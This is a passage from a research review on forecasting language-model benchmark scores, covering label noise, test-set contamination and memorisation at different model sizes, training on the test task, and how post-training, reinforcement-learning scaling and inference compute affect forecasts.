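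Fable 5's score, the highest, could also be due to luck. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach that level roughly one time in three. Other results make pure luck less likely. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and rose similarly when it rated one proposal at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, it scored 69%, more than three standard errors above chance.

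Those settings also affect comparisons between models. Adjusting only the reasoning effort changed Fable 5's score by 12 points, and most models scored lower when the prompt left out the researchers' scoring guide. A newer model tested with less reasoning effort or a different prompt could easily score lower than an older one even if its judgment is no worse.

The labels are also uncertain. Other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *TASTE* calculated that the human judges spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither the judges nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

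The results on the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same research question, do resemble a distractor task. If Fable 5's 60% and 69% come from the same setup, it got only about four of those 18 right. Someone guessing at random would do that badly less than 2% of the time. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. Yet 42% of the models' explanations on these pairs suggested that this had driven the choice, compared with 5% on the rest. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

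So the models may have been doing an easier task, checking whether a proposal answers the question, instead of judging whether the research is worth doing. A weaker model that could do neither would score higher on these pairs by guessing. But 18 pairs is a very small sample, and Baig and colleagues did not show that the bias grows from one generation of models to the next.

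## How does contamination distort forecasts as models grow?

Scores can also rise because of contamination, which means that benchmark questions, or close copies of them, have got into the training text. Larger models memorise more from the same number of copies, so contamination changes the slope of the curve as well as its height. It would do little harm to a forecast if it added the same number of points to every model's score.

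### Larger models memorise more

Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured how memorization changes with model size in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters and public training text. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from that text and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points.

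To test whether larger models are simply better at guessing how a passage continues, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

We can infer little about ordinary text from the 40% figure, because the sample was chosen to include many heavily duplicated passages. Passages were easier to extract when they had more copies or when the model was given a longer opening. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

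### What memorisation does to a curve

Let a be the share of a benchmark's questions that a model can solve by itself, c the share that leaked into its training text, and r the recall rate, which is the share of leaked questions whose answers it remembers. If a model gets a question right whenever it can either solve it or remember it, then

observed score = a + c × r × (1 − a)

The last term covers the leaked questions that the model has memorized but could not otherwise solve. In this invented example, 20% of the questions leaked.

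| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, a | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Recall rate, r | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Observed score | 40% | 52% | 65% |

True accuracy rises by 10 points at each step, but the observed score rises by 12 and then by nearly 13. A straight line through the first two observed scores predicts 64% for the large model, which scores 65%. The forecast looks accurate, but the model can solve only 60% of new questions of the same kind. Testing a curve on held-out larger models therefore doesn't reveal contamination.

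Once recall stops improving, contamination makes gains in ability look smaller rather than larger. If r is 1 at every size, the observed score is 0.2 + 0.8a, and each 10-point gain in ability adds only 8 points to the score.

The formula assumes that leaked questions are as hard as the rest and that the same share leaked to every model. It also assumes that a model is equally likely to memorize the questions it could have solved anyway and the ones it couldn't, which is probably the most important assumption. The large model has memorized 12% of the benchmark. Its score would stay at 60% if it could have solved all of those questions anyway, but would rise to 72% if it could have solved none of them.

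### Experiments with deliberate leaks

Recall is hard to measure in a commercial model whose training text is secret, so researchers train their own models and insert test questions into the training text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) combined questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU. They inserted some of the questions at random positions, between 4 and 144 times each, and kept 10,000 others out.

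The table gives accuracies from an experiment in which each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla paper recommended. The recall rates come from the formula above with c = 1, because every question in the "seen" columns had leaked. Recall here means only that having seen a question turned a wrong answer into a right one.

| Parameters | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 144 times | Recall, 4 copies | Recall, 144 copies |
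|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 96.5% | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 95.5% | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 96.1% | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 95.4% | 0.32 | 0.90 |

When the training data contains four copies of each benchmark question, accuracy rises by 19.5 points from the smallest model to the largest, about twice the 9.8-point rise on unseen questions. With 144 copies, even the smallest model has memorized nearly all the questions, so the curve is flat even though larger models do better on unseen questions. If only a fifth of the benchmark had leaked, with four copies of each leaked question, its score would rise by 11.8 points.

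In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of model size in larger models. They tested translation with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, both trained on the same 325 billion tokens. Starting from saved checkpoints, they continued training with test sentences and their translations mixed in 1, 10 or 100 times. They scored the models' translations with BLEU, which rates how closely the wording matches a reference translation, on a scale up to 100. Contamination raised the smaller model's score by at most about 9 points and the larger model's by up to 30. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much.

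Translated sentence pairs are also good training material, so some of the gain could have been real improvement in translation. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues tested the models on the next year's test sets, which had not leaked. The average gains on the leaked sets were up to 26 points larger, so the biggest gains came mostly from memorization.

A model also seems to need some competence at a task before leaked answers help it. The researchers had left Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba out of the training text, and adding even 100 copies of the test sentences in those languages made almost no difference to the larger model. If this holds for other skills, recall of leaked answers and real ability may start to rise at about the same model size, and the performance curve alone would not show which caused the rise.

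The factor of 2.5 is rough because it comes from two model sizes with one random initialisation each, and because equal differences in BLEU don't always mean equal differences in quality. The gap between the two models was smaller with another measure of translation quality.

Memorising a written solution is harder than memorising which option is right, because the model has to reproduce a long sequence of tokens correctly. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The share of problems solved changed little with up to 10 copies, but rose sharply at around 100.

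The same number of copies lowered the loss on the solutions by a larger factor in larger models, even though those models had also trained on more clean text. A hundred copies made up about 20% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 2% of the largest model's. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the 344-million-parameter models solved almost none, however many copies they had seen, so none of the gain was mathematical skill.

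In the noise experiments by Heineman and colleagues, loss on the reference solutions gave a much clearer signal than accuracy, but memorisation lowers that loss directly. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each series of models to estimate the loss that it would approach with unlimited compute. This limit fell from 3.594 with no copies of the test set in the training data to 0.035 with 316 copies. Nearly all models trained on at least one copy had a loss below 3.594, and the researchers conclude that, if the fit holds, adding one copy can lower loss further than unlimited compute without it. But the estimate of 3.594 comes from only five small models. It implies that even unlimited clean training would leave the correct token with a typical probability of under 3%, which is hard to believe.

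### More text works against larger size

Bordt and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of text separately. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, including four copies of each question raised scores by 5 points at 124 million parameters and 20 points at 1.6 billion. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies raised scores by 18 points when it trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, but had no detectable effect at 300 tokens per parameter.

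Training on more text reduces the effect of contamination because models forget. When Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions during one early stretch of training, the advantage on those questions disappeared after another 100 tokens of clean text per parameter, even for questions that had been inserted 144 times. The clean text has to be new, since part of the effect on the model's loss remained when it instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

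Larger models take longer to forget benchmark data seen in training. Adding four copies of four benchmarks to OLMo-7B's training data raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Training on ordinary text for 13% of the remaining run then removed 87% of that gain. A version with about a sixth as many parameters forgot at the same rate with about a sixth as many tokens.

Whether a model retains leaked questions therefore depends roughly on how much new text it sees per parameter after the leak, which depends on how a developer builds a series of models. Developers often train every size on the same text. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to about 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model, 210 for the 70-billion one and 37 for the 405-billion one. The largest model is therefore the most likely to retain leaked questions, which would make a curve fitted to the three models' scores too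 steep. The translation experiment has the same design, with 325 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and about 41 for the larger. The factor of 2.5 might have been lower if the amount of text had grown with model size.

When the text does grow with the model, the two effects partly cancel. In the table above, the gain from four copies rose from 6 points to 11 and then 16 as the models grew, but it was no larger than 16 in the biggest model.

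Wei, Godbole and colleagues, in *Hubble*, saw dilution at a larger scale, in models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The models memorised inserted text better when it made up a larger share of the training text, and they could forget text that appeared only early in training. To explain both effects, *The Contamination Paradox* proposes that how much of a test a model memorises depends on its capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising the test lowers the training loss). The incentive shrinks as the leaked test makes up a smaller share of the training tokens.

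The models in the MATH experiment probably had enough storage space for the test set. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens. Even at 20 bits each, enough to pick one token out of a million, they would fill only about 2% of the capacity of the 344-million-parameter model. The models were more likely held back because the test set had to compete with all the other text they were learning to predict.

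Dilution also requires the extra text to be free of benchmark data, but a larger web crawl will probably contain more copies of popular benchmarks. If the number of copies grows in proportion to the text, the leaked share stays the same and adding text no longer offsets the effect of model size.

### Tests with new questions

Researchers can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing models' scores on the old and new ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, using 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, that people wrote without help from language models. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other annotators solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in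 15 minutes, so the new set was not harder.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, but the strongest models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral kept test problems out of the training data for its largest model alone, so they infer that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

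The formula gives the same result, because the gap between leaked and new tests, c × r × (1 − a), shrinks as a model approaches 100%. With c = 0.2 and r = 0.6, the gap is 6 points for a model that can solve half of the questions and 0.6 points for one that can solve 95%. A gap of 0.6 points is no larger than the standard error of one score on 1,205 questions, so a strong model that shows no drop may still have memorised many answers. Contamination is therefore easiest to see in the middle of a curve, where models are large enough to memorise answers but still too weak to solve most of the questions. To correct a trend, a forecaster has to test every model in the series on the new questions, because they can't infer the gap at one size from the gap at another.

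Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had memorised it. But that probability accounted for only about 36% of the variation in rank, so leaked questions may not be the only cause.

New test questions can also leak into training data once they are published, and Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025. Newer tests are much harder. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the 50 physics problems in TheoPhysEval, which are unpublished, so the score can't come from memorised answers to those problems.

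### What overlap searches miss

Developers usually look for leaked questions by searching the training text for runs of words or tokens that also appear in the benchmark. Bordt and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers used this method and estimated that contamination might have added up to 8 points on PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 14 on HellaSwag. Kocyigit and colleagues flagged a test example if a single match covered more than 70% of its source or target tokens. They found that about 10% of their test examples were already in their public training text before they inserted any themselves.

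Such searches miss paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead compared texts by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its fine-tuning data, then had a language model judge whether the closest matches were equivalent. Every problem in MBPP had at least one equivalent among its 100 closest matches, as did 76% of problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of 70% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

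A high count of equivalents doesn't prove that scores are inflated. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list. This is a common exercise, and a model that learned to do it from other people's code still has the skill the problem tests.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half the problems in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MBPP, exact copies raised scores by 17 points on the half used for training and by 2 on the other half, while reworded copies raised them by 9 and 7 points, respectively. On MuSR, a set of multistep reasoning problems, both kinds of copy added about 20 points on both halves but did not improve scores on a similar benchmark. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles barely raised scores.

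The same material would probably have less effect if it were spread through trillions of tokens of pretraining text. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, also wrote the reasoning for the training answers, which may account for part of the gain. But if training on some questions raises scores on the rest of the benchmark, it will probably also raise scores on new questions written in the same style. A comparison like the one between GSM8K and GSM1k would then underestimate the inflation.

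Contamination in one language can also raise scores in others. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, by Tan, Chen and colleagues, studies Bloomz, a model trained on the translation benchmark FLORES-200. Bloomz improved even in translation directions it had not been trained on, because it had memorised the target sentences. A search for matching sentence pairs would miss this contamination.

*Spiking the training data to adjust for test set contamination* proposes estimating the effect of leaked test questions instead of trying to find them all. A developer would insert some test questions into the training text at known rates, then use the model's behaviour on those questions to adjust its test score for other leaks. For a forecast, the developer would have to do this at every model size, because the effect of a leak changes with size.

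### Practice on the kind of task

A model can also score higher on a benchmark after training on similar questions, even if it never sees the benchmark's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and treat it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. It includes adding question-and-answer data to pretraining and choosing training text by its effect on benchmark scores.

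They describe accuracy with the formula

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θ × N

where C is training compute, c_e is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' advantage at equal compute. On MMLU with answer letters, it was about 7 points.

The newer models' advantage on MMLU fell to less than one point with full answer texts instead of answer letters. This is evidence against leaked answers as another cause of the advantage, since they should help in any format. It is not conclusive, because a model may have memorised a question together with its answer letter. HellaSwag provides better evidence against leakage, because the newer models' advantage there also appeared only with letters, and evaluators normally use HellaSwag without letters, so leaked copies are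 less likely to include them.

The proposed correction is to give every model the same practice before testing it. For MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and θ fell to 0.5 points. To test the correction, they also fine-tuned copies of the older models on practice questions, which raised their scores above the originals' by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving both groups the full practice afterwards cut each difference to 0.6 points.

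The correction also changes comparisons between model families. Before it was applied, no Pythia model beat chance on MMLU and Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2, but afterwards all three families followed similar trends. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best score available at each level of compute also shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

The jump in MMLU scores moved gradually as models practised more:

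| Practice examples | Compute at which scores start to rise | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 95% |

A forecaster whose largest model was trained with 5 × 10^21 operations would see only chance-level scores if the models had not practiced the task, but would already see scores rising with scale if they had practiced on 16,000 examples. A developer who adds exam-style questions to the training data between generations will change the scale at which scores jump, and a curve fitted to the older generation will miss the change.

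The corrected curve predicts how a model will score after the same fine-tuning, which suits developers who plan to fine-tune for a particular task. It doesn't predict the score of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. The correction also isn't designed to remove leaked answers, although fine-tuning may overwrite some of them. In the MATH experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the benchmark's separate training problems. Loss on the test solutions then fell in models that had been trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set and rose in those trained on more, perhaps because the latter forgot memorised solutions faster than they learned mathematics. All the models in the experiment were very small, and larger ones may not forget in the same way.

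## What does post-training do to a forecast made from the base model?

Most of the curves so far describe base models, but the systems people use have also gone through post-training. A forecast for such a system has to cover both how good the base model will be and how post-training will change it. Post-training teaches a model to answer in the expected format. It can also draw out abilities that the base model rarely shows, such as working through a problem before answering. It can add new abilities, such as using a web browser, and weaken old ones.

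*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of several models on 94 tasks that test knowledge of statistical distributions. All the models did poorly, but instruction tuning raised the score from zero on a number of tasks and lowered the score on a few. If base models score zero at every size, their scores can't be used to predict how well the tuned model will do.

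### Do the best base models stay the best?

Stronger base models usually stay ahead on general tests after fine-tuning. *OpenDataArena* (2025) fine-tuned three base models on many datasets. Qwen3 had the highest median score in all five domains, and Llama 3.1 generally trailed Qwen2.5. In specialised domains, though, the choice of fine-tuning data mattered a great deal, and poor data could badly damage a model.

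*No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned every model on the same data. 801-30B-A3B came second to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 13 general benchmarks, both before and after fine-tuning. But on five specialised tests after fine-tuning, it averaged 28.7%, compared with 20.5% for Qwen3.5. A developer who chose by the general benchmarks would have picked the weaker model for the specialised work.

Multiple-choice scores are a particularly poor guide to open-ended tasks. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found only a weak correlation between base models' scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and their instruction-tuned versions' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. They propose showing the base model two answers to the same request, one that meets every item on a checklist and one that fails one to five of them. The model only has to pick the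 better answer, not write one. Base models' scores on this task had a correlation of 0.91 with the tuned models' results on a test of complex instructions. The scores also correctly predicted that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would overtake a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after reinforcement learning.

This method ranks existing base models but does not predict a larger model's score. The smallest model compared had 4 billion parameters, and much smaller ones might fail simply because they have to choose between options labelled A and B.

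Scores from partway through post-training can mislead too. Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that a high score after fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a high score at the end. In one of its experiments, Qwen3 models fine-tuned in different ways had similar scores after reinforcement learning.

### When fine-tuned loss improves but the score doesn't

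One might hope to do better by measuring loss on the task itself, after fine-tuning. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the run on translation, and fitted two formulas:

BLEU score = (log(A × D^α))^β

fine-tuned loss = E + F / D^γ

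D is the number of pretraining tokens, and the other letters are fitted numbers. If β is 1, every tenfold increase in pretraining text adds the same amount to the BLEU score. Isik and colleagues fitted each formula to the four checkpoints with the least pretraining and checked it on the later ones.

Both formulas worked well when the pretraining text was half English and half the target language. With English text alone, they still worked for translation into German and Romanian. For French, the BLEU score stopped following its formula after a certain amount of pretraining and sometimes fell, while the fine-tuned loss kept improving as predicted. A developer who watched only the loss would have concluded that more English text was helping.

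Isik and colleagues put this down to a poor match between the pretraining text and the task, combined with a fairly small fine-tuning set. They measure the match with

alignment = P_s × P_t + 0.7 × P_s + 0.8 × P_t

where P_s and P_t are the shares of the source and target languages in the pretraining text. An even mix gets 1 and English alone gets 0.7. But English alone gets 0.7 for German, Romanian and French alike, and only French went wrong. Pretraining on French or Romanian alone, with an alignment of zero, did not disturb the English-to-German curve either. A poor match is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show which task will leave its curve or when.

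The size of the fine-tuning set also matters. With billions of tokens of German or French translation data for fine-tuning, pretraining made little or no difference to the BLEU score, so there would have been almost no effect for a curve based on pretraining to predict.

### Can longer pretraining make the final model worse?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. They chose the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each checkpoint and averaged three fine-tuning runs.

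The base model improved throughout pretraining on every task evaluated. After fine-tuning on the Anthropic-HH dataset, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on ARC. Overall, it performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. A forecast from the base model would have predicted an improvement.

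Springer and colleagues found drops on several benchmarks and reproduced the effect in small models under controlled conditions. This is stronger evidence than a 2% drop on one benchmark, which could be noise. Heineman and colleagues saw the ARC-Challenge score of a similar-sized model vary by up to 1.7 points between late checkpoints.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters. They trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

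Suppose that with more pretraining, a base model's perplexity falls from 20 to 18 and then 17, but the same fine-tuning raises it by 1, then 2, then 4. Perplexity after fine-tuning is then 21, 20 and 21. The first two results suggest steady improvement with more pretraining, but the third is worse than the second.

A smaller learning rate reduces the damage, but the model may learn the new task less well. Even with the best learning rate for the new task, some but not all of the small models got worse with more pretraining.

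The small-model experiments also avoid a weakness in the OLMo-1B comparison. The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints had a lower learning rate as well as more training text. In the small-model experiments, the learning rate fell to zero in every run. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the learning rate's role in more detail.

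It is uncertain how much this matters for large models. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in OLMo-7B trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model. Llama 3 8B, with about 1,900, lies in between. Developers often train small models on far more text per parameter than large ones, so in a series of released models the problem could appear only in the small ones, which would distort any curve fitted to them.

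Reinforcement learning may harm other abilities less than fine-tuning on worked solutions does. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the average score on six non-mathematical benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it about the same. But the effect of reinforcement learning can vary between models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. The Gemma model had already had instruction tuning and the Qwen model had not, so the difference may come from earlier post-training as much as from pretraining.

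### Converting a gain into compute

An early attempt to put post-training on the same scale as pretraining is in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023). Their compute-equivalent gain answers the question of how much more training compute would have improved the score by as much as a given technique did:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
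2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is chain-of-thought prompting, in which solved problems lead the model to write out its reasoning. On the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM with this technique beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without it. Both were trained on 780 billion tokens, so by the usual estimate of 6ND the smaller model took 2.9 × 10^23 operations to train and the larger one 2.5 × 10^24. The gain is therefore at least 8.7, which Davidson and colleagues round to 9.

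Most of the surveyed techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Any fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

A technique's gain varies a lot between tasks and also changes with scale, which makes forecasting harder. If the gain were always 10, a forecaster could read the base curve at ten times the model's actual compute. But Toolformer, for example, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, had a gain of more than 20 on mathematics and none on translation, although one of its tools was a translation system. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more, which makes the curve steeper as well as higher.

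The measure also fails when a model without the technique can't do the task at all. Davidson and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that planned and ran chemistry experiments with laboratory hardware. No amount of extra pretraining would have let a model without access to the hardware do the same.

### Forecasting a reinforcement-learning run

Reinforcement learning is now too large a part of training to treat as a small correction. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of that model's pretraining compute, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1.

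They model the pass rate R after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning as

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R_0 is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Two of their runs show why the ceiling and the speed need separate numbers. One run allowed the model about 14,000 tokens per answer and had A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542. The other allowed about 32,000 tokens and had A = 0.645, B = 1.89 and C_mid = 11,272. The table shows how much of its total gain each run has made at different points, according to its fitted curve.

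| GPU-hours | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 70% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 90% | 34% |
| 16,000 | 97% | 66% |
| 50,000 | Over 99% | 94% |

The run with longer answers looks much worse early on, but it eventually overtakes the other because its ceiling is higher. A developer who compared the two after 4,000 hours without fitting curves would probably have dropped the better one.

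In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's run, leaving out the earliest part, and continued the run to 100,000. They also fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and continued that run to 45,000. Both runs stayed close to the predicted curves. A power law fitted to the same part of the 8-billion-parameter run predicted a ceiling of 100%, but the pass rate was levelling off near 65%.

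These forecasts were accurate, but little improvement remained to be predicted. According to its fitted curve, the 8-billion-parameter run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The difference is at most about 3 percentage points of pass rate, so a forecaster who assumed no further progress would have done nearly as well. Scout's run went from 90% of its total gain to 98%, a difference of at most about 6 points. The forecast for the run with longer answers was a harder test, because that run kept improving quickly for much longer.

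The curve also works only if the training method is stable, because its formula can only rise and so can't predict a collapse. When Khatri and colleagues copied DeepSeek's published recipe, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Even with their own stable recipe, three identical runs gave ceilings that differed by up to about 0.02.

Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate mostly on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues also tested other kinds of task. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs on Qwen3-14B and predicted the scores up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The predictions were reliable for mathematics and the average over all benchmarks, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

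A simpler formula, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, was often almost indistinguishable from the sigmoid over the first 200 steps. The early data therefore could not show which of the two a run would follow later. The run trained only on mathematics went on to follow the simpler formula more closely, while the run that included coding problems levelled off like the sigmoid.

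### From pretraining to the result after reinforcement learning

Even a perfect version of this method would come too late for many purposes, because it needs the first part of the reinforcement-learning run, and by then the developer has already paid for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues state that their formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, and they leave the link with pretraining compute to future work. The ceiling was 0.61 for the 8-billion-parameter model with their standard settings and 0.71 for Scout, and the formula could not have predicted the second number from the first.

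Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) supply such a link in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, though mostly for chess. Chess let them train many small models and check every move exactly. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sequences of candidate moves that serve as written reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For the last stage they used four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Their formula is

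R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The first term gives the score at a reference amount of reinforcement learning, C_ref. The second gives how many points each further tenfold increase in C adds.

Models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score strengthened as reinforcement learning went on, from 0.93 in absolute value at 10^16 operations to 0.99 at 10^20. Loss was a worse predictor of the scores models had before reinforcement learning. So post-training doesn't always make scores harder to forecast, though every model here had the same post-training recipe.

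Models with more pretraining text also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Suppose one model scores 30% after a reference amount of reinforcement learning and gains 4 points for each tenfold increase, while another scores 40% and gains 6. After one tenfold increase they score 34% and 46%, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 12. A forecaster who added the same number of points to every base model's score would underestimate the stronger model.

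According to the fitted formula, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning also grows with the budget, from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. A developer who follows this plan changes the post-training along with the base model, so the forecast has to account for both.

Shen and colleagues tested the formula by leaving out each run in turn and predicting it from a fit to the others. The formula predicted the runs well, but they gave it the true pretraining loss, and most of the left-out runs lay within the range of the others, so this is a weaker test than forecasting a much larger model. They fitted the formula only on puzzles of medium difficulty, because strong models scored close to the maximum on the easy ones.

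They found the same pattern in mathematics when they tested a 1-billion-parameter language model at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion pretraining tokens. More pretraining gave higher scores after reinforcement learning, with none of the decline that Springer and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, since even 200 tokens per parameter is far below the level at which OLMo-1B got worse, and the two groups used different post-training. But all 14 points come from one model size, so nobody has yet shown that the formula can use results from small language models to predict those of large ones.

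### How much computing may the model do per answer?

A released model's score also depends on inference-time compute, the computation it uses to answer each question. In one technique from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, a model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model picks the best. This improved scores by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute. Newer models can be set to reason for longer or shorter, and changing that setting alone changed Fable 5's score on TASTE by 12 points.

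The number of attempts can determine whether reinforcement learning seems to help. Cheng and colleagues most often found that it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. Suppose a base model solves half of a benchmark's problems with probability 0.3 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.01. Its pass@1 is 15.5%, and its pass@1024 is almost 100%. If reinforcement learning raises the 0.3 to 0.8 and reduces the 0.01 to zero, pass@1 rises to 40% but pass@1024 falls to 50%.

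Post-training can also raise the success rate over many attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. In the larger chess models, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but left pass@16 nearly flat, and extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more. A curve for one number of attempts therefore can't be used to predict performance at another.

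Giving a base model many attempts at each task may still help a forecaster, because it can reveal abilities that a single attempt usually misses. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, base models with a higher pass@k generally also had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning.

It is less clear how often reinforcement learning enables a model to do something that the base model could not do at all. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of their trained Qwen model's answers used an approach missing from 16 base-model answers to the same question. But an approach that the base model uses in 1% of its answers would be missing from a sample of 16 answers 85% of the time. In chess, Shen and colleagues could compare the probabilities of all legal moves. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also reinforced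 wrong moves.

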